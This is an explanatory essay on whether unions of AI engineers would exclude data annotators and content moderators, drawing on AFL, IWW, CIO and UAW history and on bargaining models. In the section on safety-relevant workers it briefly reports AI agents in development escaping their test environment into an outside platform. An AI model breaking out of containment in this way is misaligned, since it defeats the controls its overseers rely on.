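# Craft and industrial unions among AI workers: would unions of engineers exclude annotators and content moderators?

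## Two ways of organising workers, and who works on an AI model

A trade union is an association of workers that bargains with employers over pay and conditions. A craft union admits workers of one trade or occupation, whoever employs them. The American carpenters' union, for example, organised carpenters and left the plasterers on the same building site to the plasterers' union. An industrial union admits everyone who works in an industry, whatever their skill, as the United Mine Workers did in the coalfields. A general union, such as Britain's Unite, recruits across trades and industries. Unite's members include bus drivers, car workers and bank staff.

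In the United States, supporters of craft and industrial unions fought each other for fifty years. The American Federation of Labor (AFL), founded in 1886, consisted mostly of craft unions. The Industrial Workers of the World (IWW) set out in 1905 to bring all wage workers into one union. The Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO) began in 1935 as a group of industrial unions inside the AFL, split off in 1938 and rejoined it in 1955.

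The AFL's craft unions kept many less skilled workers out, and people who organise at AI companies now face a similar problem. AI engineers are the researchers and software engineers who design, train and deploy models, and they usually work for the AI company itself. Annotators, also called data labellers or raters, label data or score a model's outputs. Content moderators review posts or model outputs and remove the harmful ones. Annotators and moderators are both data workers, and most of them work for a vendor, an outside firm that supplies their labour to the AI company.

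### Joining a union and having its contract

A worker becomes a union member by signing up and paying dues. The bargaining unit is the defined group of workers for whom a union negotiates with an employer. An employer recognises a union when it accepts, by choice or because the law compels it, that the union bargains for that unit.

Staff in London at Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, put forward two unions, Unite and the Communication Workers Union (CWU), and first sought voluntary recognition. After a series of meetings that left staff feeling ignored, the unions applied on 12 November 2026 to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles such disputes. They want it to confirm that they have enough support for a ballot, whose result the company would have to respect. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a WIRED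 report, says about 1,000 staff in product-focused roles would "qualify for union membership" if the effort succeeds. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, says the unions are negotiating for 1,200 people. Both numbers are best read as estimates of the bargaining unit, because DeepMind staff can already join the CWU or Unite. The ballot would settle whether the company has to bargain with those unions.

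A worker can end up outside a union's protection in two ways. Exclusion from membership means that the union's own rules, fees or tests keep the worker from joining, a practice for which the AFL's craft unions are notorious. Exclusion from the bargaining unit means that the worker may join, but the union's contract with the employer does not cover them. This can happen without hostility. A unit of DeepMind's own staff leaves out every rater on a vendor's payroll, even if every engineer would welcome them.

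In the United States, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU), part of the Communications Workers of America (CWA), signs up raters who work on Google's products through vendors. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) quotes Google as saying that the raters at one such vendor, a Hitachi subsidiary, "are employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet". An essay in IPS Journal points out that American law obliges an employer to bargain only with its own employees. A rater can therefore belong to the same union as a Google engineer and have no claim on any contract that Google signs.

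In *The Hidden Human Labor Behind AI*, Jaffe interviewed Craig Gent, a researcher who studied warehouses and other logistics work. Gent described agency workers whom the union did not represent and who earned 70% of what the in-house staff earned. They agreed among themselves to work at 70% of the pace.

### From raw data to release

Outsiders know more about the people behind Google's Gemini than about those behind most other models, mainly because Gemini's raters have talked to reporters and joined a union. The fullest account is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025), a survey of 160 American data workers with 15 long interviews. The union and its partner TechEquity, an advocacy group, recruited participants through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances may well have been more likely to respond.

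Building an AI model starts with collecting text and images. Engineers employed directly by the AI company, many of them in California and London in Google's case, buy datasets and scrape the web, and the company occasionally pays data workers to contribute material. Content moderators, who mostly work for contractors, have already reviewed much of what engineers scrape from social media. Engineers then run pretraining, in which the model learns to predict this material, with few annotators involved.

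Annotators are needed when the model can write fluently but not yet reliably give useful answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or score a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the answers they preferred. Other annotators write good answers for the model to imitate. In May 2025, by Fraizer's count, about 1,400 raters in the United States did this kind of work on Google's products for GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary. GlobalLogic employed some of them directly and took others from at least seven staffing firms. A rater in Texas might be paid by the staffing firm Digitive, follow GlobalLogic's instructions and spend the day grading a Google product. Shannon Wait, an AWU organiser, estimated that Google may use as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors.

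Google plays down the importance of these people's work. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a Guardian investigation in which the company said that ratings help it measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". That may be true of scores, but Ricardo Levario, one of GlobalLogic's first 25 "super raters", told Fraizer that the job often meant rewriting the AI's responses and drafting detailed instructions that went into training.

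For harder subjects, companies hire expert raters. According to bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), platforms such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier recruit coders, lawyers and investment bankers to train models for OpenAI, Meta and others. Red-teamers attack a model with prompts designed to draw out false, biased or dangerous answers. Some are engineers at the AI company, but companies also buy red-teaming by the task. A former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about a job in which workers had two hours to make a model misbehave and were paid nothing if they failed.

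Moderators work at the start of the chain and again near its end. Rachael Sawyer, a GlobalLogic subcontractor, helped train Google's AI to filter out hateful and violent content, including child sexual abuse material. Workers in Kenya at Sama, an OpenAI vendor, read passages describing murder and rape so that ChatGPT could learn to detect such text. After engineers release a model, raters keep testing it, and the cycle starts again with the next version.

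Google's arrangement is ordinary for the industry. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (Silva, 2026), written for the Dutch research group SOMO, uses public sources to link Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia to at least 30 suppliers of data work. Google and Microsoft each had 15. The true numbers are probably higher, since Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they use. Twenty of the 30 suppliers are headquartered in the United States, but much of the work happens elsewhere. Silva's examples include Filipino workers who labelled data for Google's self-driving cars through the vendor Scale AI, and staff of the vendor Covalen in Dublin, whose work for Meta includes AI training. Fortune (2025) reported that contract staff of all kinds became the majority of the global workforce at Google's parent company, Alphabet,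 in 2018.

### What they earn and what they studied

Pay figures for these groups come from very different kinds of sources, and nobody has collected them using a single method. For engineers, McMurray's *The highest paying AI jobs* averages the salaries in American firms' filings for skilled-worker visas, which leave out stock. OpenAI's London figure comes from company accounts, by way of the Guardian and a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026). It covers all 110 employees, including some in sales or government affairs, though AI researchers get the largest packages. The super raters' figure comes from WIRED's reporting, relayed in Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. The Kenyan figure comes from a 2023 Time investigation, summarised in the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

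| Group | Employer and place | Pay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI engineers and other visa holders | Anthropic, United States | about $264,000 a year on average, before stock | McMurray |
| All staff | OpenAI, London | about £2.3 million each in 2025, stock included | 凤凰网 |
| Expert raters | Platforms such as Mercor | rates reaching $150 an hour and beyond | bianet |
| Super raters, direct hires | GlobalLogic, United States | $28 to $32 an hour | Outlook Business |
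| Super raters, through other firms | Staffing firms for GlobalLogic, United States | $18 to $22 an hour | Outlook Business |
| Data workers of all kinds | 28 vendors, United States | median $15 an hour, about $22,620 a year | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Reviewers of toxic text | Sama, Kenya | as little as $1.32 an hour, take-home | Stanford Social Innovation Review |

The Anthropic average is nearly twelve times what the median American data worker in the survey earns in a year, partly because that worker gets only 29 paid hours a week. Over a 40-hour week, the Anthropic salary comes to about $127 an hour, less than the best expert raters charge. But those raters have no stock and no guarantee of work the next week.

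The two rows for super raters matter more for a union than the extremes do. Both groups did the same work on the same products, but those hired through a staffing firm earned roughly a third less. That difference can be explained by who employed them, but not by skill.

Annotators as a group are not unskilled either. In a study described by the UCLA Anderson Review, more than half of the participants, who did data work on several online platforms, had a bachelor's degree. The researchers did not aim for a representative sample, so the share may not hold for data workers in general, and is even less likely to hold for those in Kenya or the Philippines. Workers told the Guardian that most of GlobalLogic's early recruits were teachers, along with some writers and a few people with physics doctorates. Tom's Hardware, again citing WIRED, reports that the company's super raters had to have a master's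 degree or a PhD.

It is wrong to call raters unskilled, though their work sometimes requires little skill. A rater with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the vendor had wanted experts in particular areas of biology but, except for one task, gave them the same work as colleagues without advanced degrees. The AFL's craft unions organised around trades that took years to learn and that employers could not easily do without. Many raters have also spent years learning something, but the vendor can replace them within weeks and often does not use what they know.

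### Who is placed to notice a danger

A safety-relevant worker is anyone whose job lets them notice, prevent or report harm from an AI system, whatever their pay or title. Many engineers fit this definition, and so do many people paid $15 an hour, because the two groups see different parts of the system.

Engineers see some dangers first. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was still developing broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, an unrelated platform where developers share models. 凤凰网's report also mentions the episode. Inside the company, the early signs of such an escape are in the logs of the test run, which raters working through a vendor's task queue never open.

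Other dangers are visible only to someone who reads the answers one at a time. A response evaluator in Arkansas, who worked for GlobalLogic through the staffing firm Cynet, found an answer from a model saying that the herbal supplement ginkgo could control tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder that some psychiatric drugs cause. The evaluator called this "completely false". An engineer looking at averages would see, at most, one low score among thousands. Andrew Lauzon, a super rater and AWU member, said managers told raters who did not know something to ask Gemini and move on. The model's own mistakes could then be fed back to it as human judgement. The scores from such a task might look normal, but the raters who had received the instruction would know what was wrong with them.

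Two questions remain. Would unions of AI engineers exclude data workers, either by refusing them membership or by signing contracts that do not cover them? And would a craft union of engineers or an industrial union of everyone who works on the model better protect safety-relevant workers who report a danger?

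## Whom the American Federation of Labor excluded, and what the industrial unions achieved

The AFL's craft unions protected their members' pay by controlling who could learn and practise a trade. Medici (2023) describes their methods in *Closing Ranks*. Most union contracts contained a closed-shop clause, under which the employer could hire only union members. The union also set the terms of apprenticeship, so it had a say in who learned the trade. Some unions admitted only American citizens, or only people born in the United States, so contractors in those trades could not hire an excluded immigrant under a closed shop, however skilled he was. Savage (1922), in *Industrial Unionism in America*, adds that high initiation fees kept out many people who might otherwise have joined.

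Unions that refused these workers membership also kept them out of the job. A union of AI engineers could not do this, because American law has forbidden the closed shop since 1947 and no AI company lets a union decide whom it trains or hires.

Some unions also had colour bars. The International Association of Machinists took the whites-only clause out of its constitution to join the AFL in 1895, then put the same rule into its initiation ritual. In 1900 the AFL amended its own constitution so that it could charter separate local unions for Black workers, a change documented in the collection *Along the Color Line*. In *Lost Ways of Organizing*, Cobble (1997), who worked through the federation's charter books, argues in partial defence that the AFL agreed to segregated locals reluctantly and often encouraged Black workers to apply for one in trades where the national union was white-only.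 Women were often denied even separate locals, because the AFL tended to refuse them a charter when the national union would not admit them. Seattle's "Lady Barbers" applied in 1918 and heard nothing from either the federation or the barbers' union.

In 1881, delegates at the founding meeting of the AFL's forerunner passed a resolution against Chinese labourers. The AFL later backed the national quotas that Congress set in 1921 and 1924, which sharply cut immigration from southern and eastern Europe. Samuel Gompers, the AFL's president for most of its first four decades, thought unskilled immigrants "allowed themselves to be used by employers". That economic complaint is hard to separate from a racial one. Fine and Tichenor (2009), in *A Movement Wrestling*, point out that the AFL disclaimed any prejudice against Europeans while it endorsed the claims of eugenicists.

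### Federal labor unions

The AFL did have a place for workers whom no craft union wanted. They could form a federal labor union, a local that belonged directly to the AFL instead of to a national union and could include workers from different trades. Any seven wage workers "of good character" could apply by sending in a petition, a small fee and an endorsement from a union official, and most had a charter within a few weeks. Gompers told the 1897 convention that these locals were "a splendid haven of protection" for the unskilled.

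Federal locals had serious defects as havens. Each had one vote at the AFL's convention regardless of size, while a national union's delegation grew with its membership. The locals paid the AFL more per member than the national unions did, but often got fewer staff and smaller strike benefits than a big national union could offer. Many lasted only a few months. Gompers also regarded them as temporary and expected their members to sort themselves into crafts later.

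Cobble thinks historians have been too hard on this system. Between 1886 and 1955 the AFL chartered about 20,000 locals of its own, some for a single trade and some mixed, and several of today's large unions, including the Teamsters and the Service Employees, began as scattered locals of this kind. This history shows that the AFL did not simply exclude unskilled workers. It does much less to answer the charge that the AFL gave them second-class membership, because a federal local had only one vote at the convention and so almost no influence there. Data workers could end up in a similar position if a union of AI engineers admitted them to a separate branch with no say over what the engineers bargained for.

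Gompers's one fixed rule was that members had to be "working for wages". He told an enquirer in 1888 that they could come from any trade if they met it, and he complained when locals tried to bring in employers and foremen. He also denied that any work was inherently unskilled. He might have found it harder to classify an AI engineer paid largely in stock than a rater.

### The Scranton Declaration and the vote of 1912

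At its 1901 convention in Scranton, Pennsylvania, the AFL made its preference for craft unions formal policy. The Scranton Declaration, also known as the Autonomy Declaration, credited the federation's growth to "organization on trade lines" and committed it to following that principle as closely as changes in production allowed. Under craft autonomy, each trade's national union governed its own members wherever they worked, so a factory blacksmith belonged in a union with other blacksmiths rather than with the people on the factory floor.

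The delegates allowed the dominant union to take in everyone in some industries. These were industries far from big towns where most people did one kind of work, or ones where only a handful of workers belonged to outside trades. Coal mining fitted this description, and the United Mine Workers kept the blacksmiths, carpenters, firemen and hoisting engineers who worked around the pits. This arrangement was meant to last only until the craftsmen could move to their own unions without harm to anyone. The delegates made these exceptions because of geography and headcount, not because they thought skilled and unskilled workers belonged together.

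The miners' delegates tried to get that concession in 1912 by asking the convention to endorse industrial unionism. A minority of the resolutions committee proposed a milder version, which called for one union per industry where practical and a federation of the crafts where most of the workers concerned objected. Both versions lost, though the milder one won about a third of the votes. National unions with more members had more votes, so the miners, the AFL's largest union, probably supplied a good part of that third. Similar resolutions continued to fail. A delegate from Portland, Oregon, warned in 1919 that an "aristocracy of union labor" would be as great a curse as an aristocracy of capitalists.

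Practice was looser than policy. Savage cites a 1915 count by Theodore Glocker of 133 national unions, most of them in the AFL. Only 28 were craft unions in the strict sense, and the rest covered several related trades. This widening seldom extended to labourers, but Glocker noticed that a union was more likely to admit them where employers had divided a job into steps so simple that immigrants could quickly learn even the harder ones, because they had become "potentially dangerous competitors". Craft unions therefore tended to recruit newcomers only when they could not stop them learning the trade.

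Members could be more exclusive than their leaders. Britain's Amalgamated Society of Engineers, a union of skilled metalworkers, decided in 1912 to admit almost everyone in the engineering shops. Many of its branches objected, and the union reversed the decision in 1915.

Divisions between craft unions could also cause strikes to fail. In 1904 the meat cutters' union, which admitted workers of every grade, struck for its least skilled and worst-paid members. The engineers and firemen who ran the refrigerating plant belonged to other unions and stayed at work, so the meat did not spoil. They later decided to strike in sympathy, but their own officials gave permission too late to help. The meat cutters always blamed their defeat on this. Losing unions do look for someone to blame, but the explanation is plausible, and it would apply equally at an AI company if raters struck while the engineers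 kept the training runs going.

### Did competition for jobs build the craft unions?

Historians have long argued that skilled workers organised to defend themselves against newcomers, but until recently nobody had local membership figures to test this. Medici estimated them from the printed proceedings of conventions held by the AFL's state federations of labour. Local unions sent delegates to these conventions roughly in proportion to their membership. If the rule was one delegate per hundred members, Medici took a local with two delegates to have 150 members. Medici also used records from five large national unions. The resulting estimates for 1900, 1910 and 1920 cover 876 counties, nearly all with some urban population or a coal mine.

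Simply comparing counties with many and few immigrants would mislead, because immigrants and unions both went where industry was growing, and immigrants may have avoided places where unions were strong. Medici therefore used a shift-share instrument, which predicts immigration from facts that local unions could not have influenced. It relies on migrants' tendency to settle near people from the same country. For example, if 1% of all the Italians in the United States lived in a county in 1890, and 500,000 more Italians arrived over a later decade and settled elsewhere, the prediction for that county is 1% of 500,000, or 5,000 Italians. Medici repeated this for each European country of origin, added up the predictions and divided by the county's 1890 population. Medici then used only the part of actual immigration that moved with the prediction, and compared each county with itself over time.

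This instrument would be misleading if unions were going to grow anyway, for unrelated reasons, in the counties where particular nationalities had clustered by 1890. Medici found no sign that the counties predicted to receive more immigrants had been changing unusually before 1890. A second version of the instrument, which used European weather to predict emigration, gave similar results.

The table shows the estimated change in each outcome when recent immigrants' share of the male working-age population rose by four percentage points, a large but not exceptional increase. Average levels are in brackets.

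| Outcome | All workers | Skilled | Unskilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a county has any union | +11 points (44%) | +10 points (44%) | +5 points (21%), not significant |
| Share of workers in unions | +1.1 points (3.6%) | +3.0 points (6.9%) | about zero (1.5%), not significant |
| Members per local | +19 (48) | +19 (48) | +8 (27), not significant |

"Unskilled" here means machine operatives, labourers and service workers. Overall, every 100 immigrants who came to the average county led to nearly 20 additional union members, and Medici calculates that without immigration the unionised share of the workforce would have been 22% lower.

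In the unskilled column, five points on a base of 21% is proportionally as large as the effect on skilled workers, so the data cannot rule out that immigration also led to some new unions of labourers. The second row is much clearer, with an estimate for the unskilled of almost exactly zero and a margin of error of about a third of a percentage point, against a gain of three points for the skilled. Medici also measured competition by how far the jobs of a county's American-born workers overlapped with those that immigrants were taking elsewhere in the country. Where the overlap was greater, immigration helped skilled unions more and unskilled unions less.

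Medici argues that all workers had a reason to organise, but only some could sustain a union. Employers could replace striking labourers with new immigrants, but replacing striking machinists took longer, which gave their union time to win a contract and then control entry to the trade. Prejudice also seems to have played a part. Unions grew more in response to immigrants from southern and eastern Europe than to those from the north and west, and more in counties where immigrants and the American-born lived apart. Medici concedes that the first result could also have an economic explanation, since southern and eastern Europeans may have been willing to work for less.

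This is good evidence that competition for jobs built craft unions. The evidence that those unions excluded the competitors is more indirect, because convention records list the locals and their delegates but not the people the locals turned away. The simple correlation between immigration and union density is only about a third as large as the causal estimate, as one would expect if immigrants had ended up where unions were growing slowly. Medici connects this gap to discrimination, though errors in the data could also produce it. Almost all the delegates were of northern or western European descent, judging by their surnames. The figures cover only AFL unions, so they miss any labourer who joined the IWW.

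Few raters at AI companies could take an engineer's job, at least not soon. Engineers compete with other engineers, so their union would have little of the motive that the AFL's machinists had for keeping out the people below them. Medici's explanation of why unions survive applies much better to AI companies, since AI engineers are hard to replace and raters are in roughly the position of the labourers of 1910. In a shorter account of the same research, Medici suggests that today's renewed interest in unions may be a response to similar pressures, among them globalisation and technological change.

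### The Industrial Workers of the World

The IWW's founders wanted the opposite of the Scranton Declaration. They opened membership to every trade, race, sex and nationality. They kept fees and dues low, and let members who changed industries transfer their cards instead of paying to join another union.

The IWW's best-known success was the early 1912 strike at Lawrence, Massachusetts, which began when the textile mills cut wages. Within days about 25,000 workers were on strike, among them Italians, Poles, Lithuanians, Syrians, Greeks and French Canadians. Many AFL leaders had maintained that such people could not be organised, and the AFL's own textile union had only a few hundred members in the city, mostly skilled. The union's president opposed the strike, but the strikers won substantial raises and overtime pay. According to Fine and Tichenor, the victory helped to set off a campaign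 that won increases for more than 250,000 textile workers across the Northeast.

Gompers called the strike "a passing event", and he turned out to be right about the IWW's branch in Lawrence. It had more than 10,000 members after the victory and fewer than 1,000 about a year and a half later. Trade was poor in 1913, and the mills got rid of activists. The IWW also weakened itself by refusing on principle to sign fixed-term contracts, which its leaders thought would restrict workers. So when the strike committee dissolved, there was no agreement to enforce. Savage, writing ten years later, described the organisation's power as "spectacular rather than continuous". Such a union can raise wages, but it is not much use to someone who reports a hazard and loses the job a year later.

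In September 1917, five months after the United States entered the First World War, federal agents raided IWW offices across the country. In 1918, a Chicago jury convicted about a hundred IWW leaders of conspiring to obstruct the war, and the judge sentenced some of them to 20 years in prison. Many states made it a crime to advocate the IWW's kind of radicalism. According to figures Medici cites, the IWW had 30,000 members in 1926 and the AFL had nearly 3.4 million.

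The prosecutions make the IWW a poor test of open admission, since a craft union whose leaders were all in prison might have collapsed too. Lawrence is a better test, because the branch there fell apart four years before the raids. Its collapse suggests that open membership brought workers in quickly and easily but was not enough to keep them.

### The CIO and the law of 1935

By the 1930s the argument inside the AFL was about mass production. Workers in car, rubber and electrical plants had joined federal labor unions in large numbers after 1933 and wanted national industrial unions of their own. The craft unions objected because they claimed the toolmakers and electricians in those plants. At the AFL's convention in October 1935, a resolution in favour of industrial charters lost by 18,024 votes to 10,933. The 38% in favour was not much more than the third in 1912, but this time the losing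 side acted. Within weeks John L. Lewis, president of the United Mine Workers, and the leaders of several other unions had formed the committee that became the CIO.

Many of the new industrial unions grew out of those federal locals. Cobble estimates that the AFL chartered between 5,000 and 6,000 locals from 1933 to 1945, and that about four in five were no longer on its lists by the end of the war. Many of those had merged into other unions rather than dissolved. In the car, electrical and rubber industries, locals that the craft unions had blocked left the AFL and became the core of unions in the rival CIO.

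The CIO had a legal advantage that the IWW never had. The National Labor Relations Act of July 1935, often called the Wagner Act, made it illegal to fire workers for joining a union, set up union elections run by a federal board, and required employers to bargain with a union that had majority support. Before the mid-1930s, no federal law had required employers in general to recognise a union.

How much of the CIO's success the Act explains is disputed, and the timing makes it hard to give the Act most of the credit. Many employers ignored it at first because they expected the Supreme Court to strike it down. Car workers occupied General Motors plants in Flint, Michigan, at the end of 1936 and had won recognition by February 1937. US Steel recognised the CIO's steelworkers in March. The Supreme Court did not uphold the Act until April. Piven and Cloward go further in *The Industrial Workers'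 Movement* and argue that the strikes of the mid-1930s mostly spread "despite existing unions rather than because of them". They say the workers' power came from their ability to disrupt production, and organisation came afterwards.

The economist Richard Freeman likewise argued that the surge in membership came from below. One of his tests was the CIO's spending per member. Nelson (2001), in *The Other New Deal and Labor*, doubts that this test proves anything, since small sums often had enormous effects, as they did at Flint.

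The strikes probably explain how the CIO got into the big companies, and the law helps to explain why it was still there ten years later. The Lawrence strikers had also stopped production and won, but their employers had no legal duty to keep bargaining. In the summer of 1937, several smaller steel companies, known together as Little Steel, defeated a CIO strike. They came to terms only in the early 1940s, after the labour board and the courts had ruled against them. Without the Act, those plants could easily have ended up without a lasting union, as Lawrence did.

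The CIO's openness to outsiders came from favourable conditions as well as its industrial structure. Its unions recruited Black workers and immigrants, whom they needed in steel, meatpacking and cars, and in the following decades the CIO became a strong voice for immigrants. Fine and Tichenor argue that unions are more welcoming when they feel secure, and that their security depends on the labour market, the number of newcomers and the government's attitude. From the New Deal onwards, all three favoured unions more than they had in Gompers's time. Fine and Tichenor note the irony that the immigration quotas of the 1920s, for which the AFL had campaigned, helped make organised labour's later generosity possible.

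### Less skilled workers in the AFL

The AFL grew faster than the CIO, which does not fit well with the usual story that the AFL neglected the unskilled and the CIO organised them. Nelson starts from an admission by the historian Irving Bernstein, who gave most of a long book on the 1930s to the AFL's failures and the CIO's rise but concluded that the AFL had "gained a decisive and permanent victory". Bernstein attributed the impression that the CIO had grown faster to Lewis's mystique, the publicity given to the car and steel campaigns, and membership records that the CIO had deliberately falsified.

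Cobble, like Christopher Tomlins in a 1979 article on the AFL's unions in the 1930s, argues that the labour movement's rise in the 1930s and 1940s owed as much to AFL unions outside mass production as to car workers and others in mass production. The Teamsters, the Carpenters and the Hotel and Restaurant Employees all grew and changed in those years, and many of their new members drove trucks, waited at tables or washed dishes. An AFL union could therefore organise less skilled workers on a large scale without becoming an industrial union in the CIO's sense.

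Some AFL unions had admitted unskilled workers alongside skilled ones for decades. Cobble lists the butchers, cigarmakers, carpenters, and iron and steel workers among them, while the machinists and the electrical workers did not admit the unskilled. The tendency may have grown stronger in the 1930s, and historians differ over why. Milton Derber thought that the shock of the CIO had pushed the AFL to reform itself. Walter Galenson gave most of the credit to the recession of 1937–38, which stopped the CIO when it was running out of money. Nelson points to the New Deal's regulation of particular industries, such as the railways, trucking and the airlines, and notes that most of the labour board's cases concerned manufacturing.

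Nelson's point weakens any claim that the Wagner Act by itself explains union growth in the period. Tomlins's weakens the assumption, tempting in the case of AI companies, that whether a union began as a craft or an industrial union determines whom it will admit. The Teamsters began with drivers of horse-drawn wagons and later took in warehouse and cannery workers. Such unions broadened their membership because they were competing with another federation, saw a chance to grow, or needed the support of less skilled workers. The Communications Workers of America began as a union of telephone workers and now includes some of Google's raters.

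Tomlins's argument does not show that the AFL was open to all workers, however, because it concerns the 1930s and after, when immigration was low and the federation had a rival. Several unions kept their colour bars beyond that decade, and many car and rubber workers left because the AFL refused to give them full industrial charters.

### Toolmakers in the United Auto Workers

Skilled workers still had separate interests after they joined the same union as everyone else. The United Auto Workers (UAW), one of the CIO's great successes, had to deal with those interests from its early years.

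At first the skilled minority was an asset. In July 1939 Walter Reuther, who ran the union's General Motors department, called a strike of tool and die makers, the craftsmen who made the equipment for the next year's models. Time's *Finger by Finger* put their number at about 8,000, against 100,000 workers who would later make parts and assemble cars. Reuther called out 800 workers at one Detroit plant, then 2,900 at four more the next day and 2,300 the day after. Without the tools, the company could not start making the new cars in the autumn. The union had split that year, and the strike helped it re-establish itself at General Motors.

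The proportions at Google may be similar, with about 1,000 DeepMind staff in the proposed bargaining unit and perhaps 12,000 AI workers at contractors. A joint union would have the advantage the toolmakers provided, a small group whose absence the company could not cover, but it would also face the problem that followed.

Toolmakers had a small share of the UAW's votes, and by the mid-1950s many of them thought that contracts written for assembly workers left them with less money and status. The Society of Skilled Trades, a small independent union, tried to draw them away. In response, the UAW's 1957 convention changed the union's constitution. According to the union's newspaper, the United Automobile Worker (1957), skilled members at General Motors gained the right to vote separately on contract matters that concerned them, choose their own stewards, ratify their own contract changes and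 take their own strike votes. Reuther, by then the union's president, told the delegates that it was a mistake to talk of one group getting more and the other less, because both had to get more.

Two new General Motors plants had shown that year that the threat was real. At Mansfield, Ohio, production workers voted for the UAW by 555 to 4, while the toolroom, voting separately, chose it by only 207 to 180 over an offshoot of the Society. At Marion, Indiana, the toolroom chose the UAW by 463 to 122. After a strike in September, the skilled workers at both plants voted on the settlement in separate meetings. Only 4 of more than 420 rejected it at Mansfield, and 7 of more than 580 at Marion. The newspaper presented this as proof that the new rules worked, but the deal also included raises of up to 63 cents an hour, which may have mattered more to the voters than the procedure did.

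The limits of the skilled trades' separate vote became clear in 2015. The Detroit Bureau reported that in November, 58% of the production workers at General Motors voted for a new contract and 59.5% of the skilled trades voted against it. The contract had 55.4% support overall, so the skilled workers must have cast only about one vote in seven. Their rejection still delayed it. Union officials met them to learn their objections, then obtained changes from the company that the union said would protect trade classifications and seniority. The union's executive board then ratified the contract without another vote. The World Socialist Web Site (2015), a fierce critic of the UAW's leadership, objected that workers would have no chance to examine the changes. The union replied that its process gave minorities a voice "while at the same time protecting the rights of the majority".

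## Bargaining models: when skilled and less-skilled workers gain from one union

Economists have modelled the choice the toolmakers faced between bargaining alongside the assembly workers and bargaining alone. *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation* (Horn and Wolinsky, 1988) describes a firm that has to reach agreement with two groups of workers. Before bargaining, the groups decide whether to form one union or two.

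In the model, skilled and less-skilled workers form a joint union if they are substitutes, meaning that one group can do much of the other's job. They form separate unions if they are complements, meaning that each group is worth more to the firm when the other is at work.

Two groups of workers gain from a joint union when they are substitutes and from separate unions when they are complements, because of what happens to the firm when only one group strikes. If the groups are substitutes, the firm carries on with the workers who stayed, so neither group can do much damage unless both strike together. If they are complements, either group can do great damage by striking alone, and each can use that threat to claim a share of everything the firm earns. Horn and Wolinsky describe the surplus in this case as "bargained for twice".

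### The arithmetic

Suppose, for simplicity, that a separate union wins half of what its members add to the company's income when the other group is already working, and that a joint union wins half of what the two groups add together. The incomes here are hypothetical, and the company earns nothing if nobody works.

Suppose an AI company earns 100 with both groups at work, 60 with only the engineers, and nothing with only the annotators, who cannot produce a model alone. Each union wins half of what its members add to earnings. The engineers add 100, so their union wins 50. The annotators raise earnings from 60 to 100, so their union wins 20. A joint union would win only 50, half of the full 100, which is too little to give the engineers 50 and the annotators 20, so at least one group will want to stay out.

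Now suppose the company earns 80 with only the engineers and 70 with only the annotators, because each group can cover much of the other's work. The engineers add 30 and win 15, and the annotators add 20 and win 10. A joint union would still win 50, twice the separate unions' combined 25, so both groups can gain by joining.

In the final case, software does most of the labelling. The company earns 95 with only the engineers and still nothing with only the annotators. Bargaining separately, the engineers' union wins 50 and the annotators' union wins 2.5. A joint union would also win 50 in total, so the engineers have no financial reason to admit the annotators.

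| Case | Income with engineers only | Income with annotators only | Engineers' union wins | Annotators' union wins | Joint union wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 60 | 0 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Substitutes | 80 | 70 | 15 | 10 | 50 |
| Automated labelling | 95 | 0 | 50 | 2.5 | 50 |

Under this rule, separate unions win more in total whenever the income with both groups (100 in every row) exceeds the sum of the two single-group incomes. With automated labelling the difference is only 5, so the groups are barely complements.

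Automated labelling also lowers the cost to the engineers of sharing a union with the annotators. If a joint union gave the annotators the 2.5 they could win alone, the engineers would get 47.5 instead of 50. With ordinary complements, matching what the annotators could win alone would cost the engineers 20 of their 50. Automation removes most of the annotators' bargaining power, and with it most of the engineers' financial reason to exclude them.

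This calculation is simpler than Horn and Wolinsky's model, in which the shares result from a series of offers and counter-offers instead of being fixed at half. The half rule also breaks down at the extreme. If losing either group would leave the company earning nothing, each union would take 50 and the owners would get nothing. The rule is a guide to which arrangement pays better, but the exact amounts are unreliable.

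Horn and Wolinsky also consider how the firm might influence the choice between one union and two. In the same example, if the groups are complements, the company keeps 30 when it faces two unions and 50 when it faces one, so it should prefer the joint union. If they are substitutes, it keeps 75 against two unions and 50 against one, so it should try to keep the groups apart.

The machinists and labourers in Medici's study resemble the automated-labelling row, with new immigrants in place of software.

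### Why joint unions may be unstable

In Upmann and Müller's model in *The Structure of Firm-Specific Labour Unions* (2013), at least one group of workers is usually better off outside a joint union, and often both are. This holds whether the two kinds of work are complements or substitutes at normal staffing levels.

Their unions bargain over pay and the number of jobs at the same time. Each union has a bargaining power, written μ, between 0 and 1, and the firm has the remainder, 1 − μ. The outcome is the deal that makes the following product as large as possible:

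(union's gain)^μ × (firm's profit)^(1 − μ)

A union with bargaining power μ = ½ splits the surplus evenly with the firm if it bargains alone. The surplus is the income left after paying each worker the lowest wage they would accept. When two unions bargain at once, each takes the other's contract as given. When the groups merge, the joint union's bargaining power is between those of the two groups.

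Upmann and Müller first prove that the firm employs the same number of people under either arrangement, so the choice of union affects only who gets the surplus. If both unions have μ = ½ and the surplus is 90, separate bargaining gives 30 to each union and 30 to the firm. A joint union with the same μ wins 45, or 22.5 for each group if they share it equally, so both groups lose by merging. The joint union asks for less because it takes into account that a raise for one group leaves less money for the other, which separate unions ignore.

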